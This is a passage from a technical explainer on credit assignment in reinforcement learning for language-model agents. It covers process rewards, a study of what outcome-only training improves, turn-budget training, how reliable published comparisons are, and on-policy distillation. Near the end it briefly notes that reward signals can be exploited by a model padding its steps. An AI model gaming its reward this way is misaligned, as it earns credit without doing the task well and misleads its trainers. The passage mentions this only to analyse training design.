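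Suppose an agent succeeds in four turns and receives a reward of 1 at the end, but makes a malformed tool call in turn 2 that carries a penalty of 0.1. Without the speed reward, the returns-to-go are 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantages are 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The penalty lowers the advantage of turn 1 as well as turn 2, but doesn't affect the later turns. The final reward counts in full toward all four turns, whether or not they contributed to the success.

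So these process rewards mostly teach good form, and the recipe assigns credit for solving the task no more finely than GRPO does. The report also doesn't explain how it computes B. B can't be the episode's average return, because subtracting that would cancel the reward for success.

MiniMax says that the process rewards substantially improve credit assignment, but its description of them includes no comparison with a run that lacks them. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the speed reward or the returns-to-go. The report does include ablations of the network's design and of keeping earlier reasoning in the agent's context. Improvements between versions can't show the rewards' effect either, because other things changed as well. For example, MiniMax attributes a rise from 26.6 to 39.8 on a test of building whole software projects to new training data.

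Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose much less. They say they use reinforcement learning, but they don't reveal which algorithm trains their current models, whether it has a critic, or whether individual steps earn rewards. OpenAI's early research on PRMs is therefore no evidence of how it trains its models today.

### What agents learn from a final reward

Training on outcomes can make an agent more successful without making its individual actions better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO and a final reward. They used four main tasks:

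- In a programming task, the agent submits a program each turn and sees which tests it passes.
- BFCL is a benchmark of calling software tools.
- InterCode-SQL involves querying a database.
- Frozen Lake is the walk across ice, here without random slipping.

With the full number of turns, training raised the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts by 4 to 20 percentage points.

To compare single actions, the researchers collected states from the middle of episodes, half from the untrained model and half from the trained one. In each state they sampled 16 actions from each model and compared the average quality of the two sets. For programming, quality was the share of tests that the submitted program passed. On Frozen Lake, they calculated the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play afterwards.

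The trained 4-billion-parameter model did better than the untrained model in only 46.8% of the programming states and 42.8% of the Frozen Lake states. Its average quality was equal to or slightly lower than the untrained model's. During training on programming, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097.

After an error, the trained model was clearly better. The researchers created these errors by making a random move away from the goal in Frozen Lake and by having a smaller model damage the code in programming.

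| | Frozen Lake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose better actions, all states | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model chose better actions, after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an error, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

On BFCL, the trained model corrected 41.4% of failed tool calls in its next action, while the untrained model corrected 27.2%. The trained model's actions also compared better with the untrained model's late in an episode than early on.

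Small changes in behaviour can add up to very different episodes. If a model becomes 10% more likely to make each of 50 particular choices, it becomes 117 times as likely to make all of them. On tasks in a computer terminal, the untrained model assigned similar probabilities to the trained model's actions and its own. But the natural-log probability of the trained model's successful episodes was on average 228 higher under the trained model than under the untrained one. Part of that gap would exist between any two different models, because a model on average gives its own text a higher probability than another model does. The gap shows that the changes accumulated, but not which of them were useful.

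A lower score for single actions isn't necessarily a fault. With ten submissions allowed, an agent loses little if its first program fails but provides useful information. The best move for a perfect player also may not be the best for a model that makes mistakes. The advantage used in training depends on how the current model would continue, which neither measure of quality reflects.

### When turns are scarce

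The weakness appears when the agent has few turns to recover. This table gives the percentage of tasks the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts, when it had a quarter of the usual turns and when it had all of them.

| Task and turn limit | Before training | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, quarter | 30.3 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| Frozen Lake, full | 61.6 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 80.0 |
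| Programming, quarter | 34.0 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 29.5 |
| Programming, full | 48.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| BFCL, quarter | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| BFCL, full | 26.4 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 33.4 |
| Database, quarter | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Database, full | 33.5 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 41.0 |

At the quarter limit, GRPO was no better than the untrained model on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse after GRPO training on all four tasks, and its programming score fell from 42.8% to 31.5%. Some Frozen Lake and BFCL tasks can't be solved in so few turns, but every programming and database task can in principle be solved with a single submission.

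On Frozen Lake, finer credit assignment largely fixed the problem. GiGPO and PPO each gained about 10 points over GRPO at the quarter limit. Rewarding moves by their exact values also kept performance steadier across turn limits. On BFCL, where no exact step score exists, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues also had a strong language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rate each action from 0 to 10 before the agent carried it out. The ratings were not reliably useful, particularly on BFCL. They conclude that good step signals help but are rarely available in realistic tasks.

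With the 8-billion-parameter model, GiGPO beat GRPO on Frozen Lake only when limited to a quarter of the turns, by 34.6% to 31.9%. With all turns available, it trailed GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 7.8 points. PPO beat GRPO on BFCL at every turn limit and with both models, by 1.7 to 3.2 points. Zhu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. They also did not pretrain PPO's critic, although critic pretraining had made a large difference in VAPO.

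Their remedy, BudgetMix, leaves the final reward unchanged but draws a random turn limit for each task during training, from 10% to 100% of the usual maximum. With GRPO and the smaller model, this raised success on Frozen Lake from 28.7% to 37.6% when agents had a quarter of the usual turns, almost as large a gain as switching to GiGPO gave. In programming, where GiGPO hadn't helped, success rose from 29.2% to 38.1%. Across tasks, models and algorithms, the average gain was 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns and about 1 point with all of them. BudgetMix also stopped single actions from getting worse during training.

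Part of the apparent credit assignment problem came from always training agents with plenty of turns. An agent that can usually retry has little incentive to get its first action right. A tighter turn limit creates that incentive without scoring individual steps.

### How reliable are the comparisons?

Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report about their experiments.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
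|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that gives one score per episode | 40 |
| An ablation of the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 |
| The extra cost of the credit method, in numbers | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

The evidence from fully matched comparisons is thin. Nearly every paper includes a comparison, but fewer than half fully match the conditions, and another 21 match them only in part. These counts reflect what the papers report, not the quality of their methods, and the papers are not a random sample.

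Repeated training is especially rare in work on reasoning, where only one of 15 papers reports it. Seven of the 42 papers repeat only the evaluation. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, training runs with the same settings ended up to 25 points apart, so a three-point lead from one run of each method is weak evidence that one method is better.

Most of these results also come from papers that introduce the winning method. Zhang removed an earlier list that contained only gains, because the papers' models, data and budgets differed too much for a ranking. Comparisons by other teams are more mixed. GiGPO still beat GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, where states often repeat. But its lead was small on Dai and colleagues' database tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found no lead with their larger model when it was allowed all its turns.

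### Better credit or more computation?

A method that samples more text can appear to assign credit better because it uses more computation. VinePPO's continuations take 30 to 40 times as much text as the answer they evaluate. With the text VinePPO uses for a group of eight answers, GRPO could compare roughly 250 to 330 complete answers. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight usually contains no right answer, but a group of 250 almost always contains one. If VinePPO does better when both methods use groups of eight, its step values may therefore not be the reason, because GRPO might have gained the same advantage from more samples.

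Comparing training time is fairer, and when Kazemnejad and colleagues did this, VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner. Counting gradient updates can also mislead. Zhang cites CARL, a method that trains only on critical actions and matched its baseline with 72% fewer updates. CARL still had to generate the episodes, so it didn't necessarily need 72% less computation. If generation takes 80% of training time, 72% fewer updates would save about 14% of that time.

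Zhang considers it an open question whether to train on many episodes with crude credit or fewer with precise credit, and suspects that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as episodes get longer. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* partly answers the question for critics, which helped mostly when batches were small.

A judge can bring in outside knowledge about the task, so an agent may improve even if the algorithm divides credit no better than before. Three training runs could separate the two effects:

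1. The first uses only the outcome reward.
2. The second adds up the judge's scores and gives every turn the same total, along with the outcome reward.
3. The third gives each turn credit for its own score, along with the outcome reward.

The gain from the first run to the second measures the value of the judge's information, and the gain from the second to the third measures the value of dividing the credit. Shuffling the scores among an episode's turns would be another useful check, since it keeps the total but removes any link between a score and its turn.

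Few experiments come close to this design. *DeepSeekMath* changed both the information and the division of credit at once. Fan and colleagues showed that a judge's scores for each turn greatly improved GRPO, but they didn't test the same scores combined into a single total. The best evidence for dividing credit more finely comes from Wei and colleagues' two-turn search agents, which did much better when the search reward went only to the search turn. However, the two versions also scaled the rewards differently.

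### Do the gains survive in larger models?

Several of the studies tested more than one model size. The table shows the lead of the method with finer credit, in percentage points.

| Method and task | Compared with | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGate, mathematics | GRPO | 3.0 (1.5 billion) | 1.6 (7 billion) |
| Dai and colleagues, databases | GRPO | 3.25 (4 billion) | 1.6 (30 billion) |
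| SWEET-RL, programming | DPO on whole episodes | 6.0 (8 billion) | 3.8 (70 billion) |
| Self-Credit, web research | Best other training method | 8.5 (8 billion) | 5.6 (32 billion) |
| GiGPO, ALFWorld | GRPO | 13.9 (1.5 billion) | About 13 (7 billion) |

The lead shrinks in most rows, though most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. One likely reason is that a stronger model succeeds more often, so outcome rewards already give it more to learn from. It may also have less room to improve. On Sokoban, however, crediting whole turns instead of tokens helped PPO more with a 7-billion-parameter model than with a 3-billion-parameter one.

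The largest model in the table has 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Nobody has published a controlled comparison at that scale, and extrapolating from a few small advantages in smaller models would be a guess.

### A teacher that scores every token

Dense feedback doesn't have to come from a PRM or a critic. In on-policy distillation, a learner writes its own answers and a stronger model, the teacher, scores every token. Because the feedback concerns the learner's own text, it covers mistakes that the learner really makes. Copying the teacher's answers would not do this. In the simplest version, the advantage of a token is

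log( π_teacher / π_learner )

where each π is the probability that the model gives to that token. Suppose the learner is equally likely to write "add" or "multiply", while the teacher gives "add" a probability of 0.9 and "multiply" 0.1. Writing "add" then has an advantage of log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59, and writing "multiply" has −1.61.

The formula comes from minimising the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of log(π_learner/π_teacher) over the tokens the learner generates. The gradient of this divergence has the same form as the policy gradient, with the log-ratio as the weight.

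As with other sampled rewards, the gradient is noisy because it depends on which word the learner writes. If a single logit controls the choice between the two words, "add" contributes 0.59 × 0.5 = 0.29 to the gradient and "multiply" contributes (−1.61) × (−0.5) = 0.80. Both push the learner towards "add", but by different amounts. Averaging over both words gives 0.55 whichever one the learner writes.

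*DeepSeek-V4* takes this average over the model's entire vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, because scoring only the sampled token gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable. Storing so many probabilities for every position would take too much memory, so DeepSeek saves the teacher's final internal state at each position and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

DeepSeek uses this distillation method to combine more than ten specialist models into one. The method replaced a stage in which earlier models were trained by reinforcement learning on tasks from different fields together. The report says that distillation avoids the loss of performance that such mixed training often causes, but its description of the method gives no figures for this. MiniMax instead trains on reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks together, arguing that training on them one after another makes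 the model worse at the earlier ones.

Distillation avoids most of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs. Nobody has to define or label steps. It is also harder to exploit, because the learner's average score can never be above 0 and reaches 0 only when the learner and teacher agree. Adding steps therefore can't earn a higher total.

But the score measures agreement with the teacher, not whether a step is right or useful. A good step to which the teacher assigns a low probability gets a negative score, and a mistake that the teacher would also make may get no penalty. The method also needs a teacher that is already good at the task. DeepSeek's specialists acquired their skills through fine-tuning and GRPO, so the token-level feedback passes on abilities learned partly from rewards for whole episodes.
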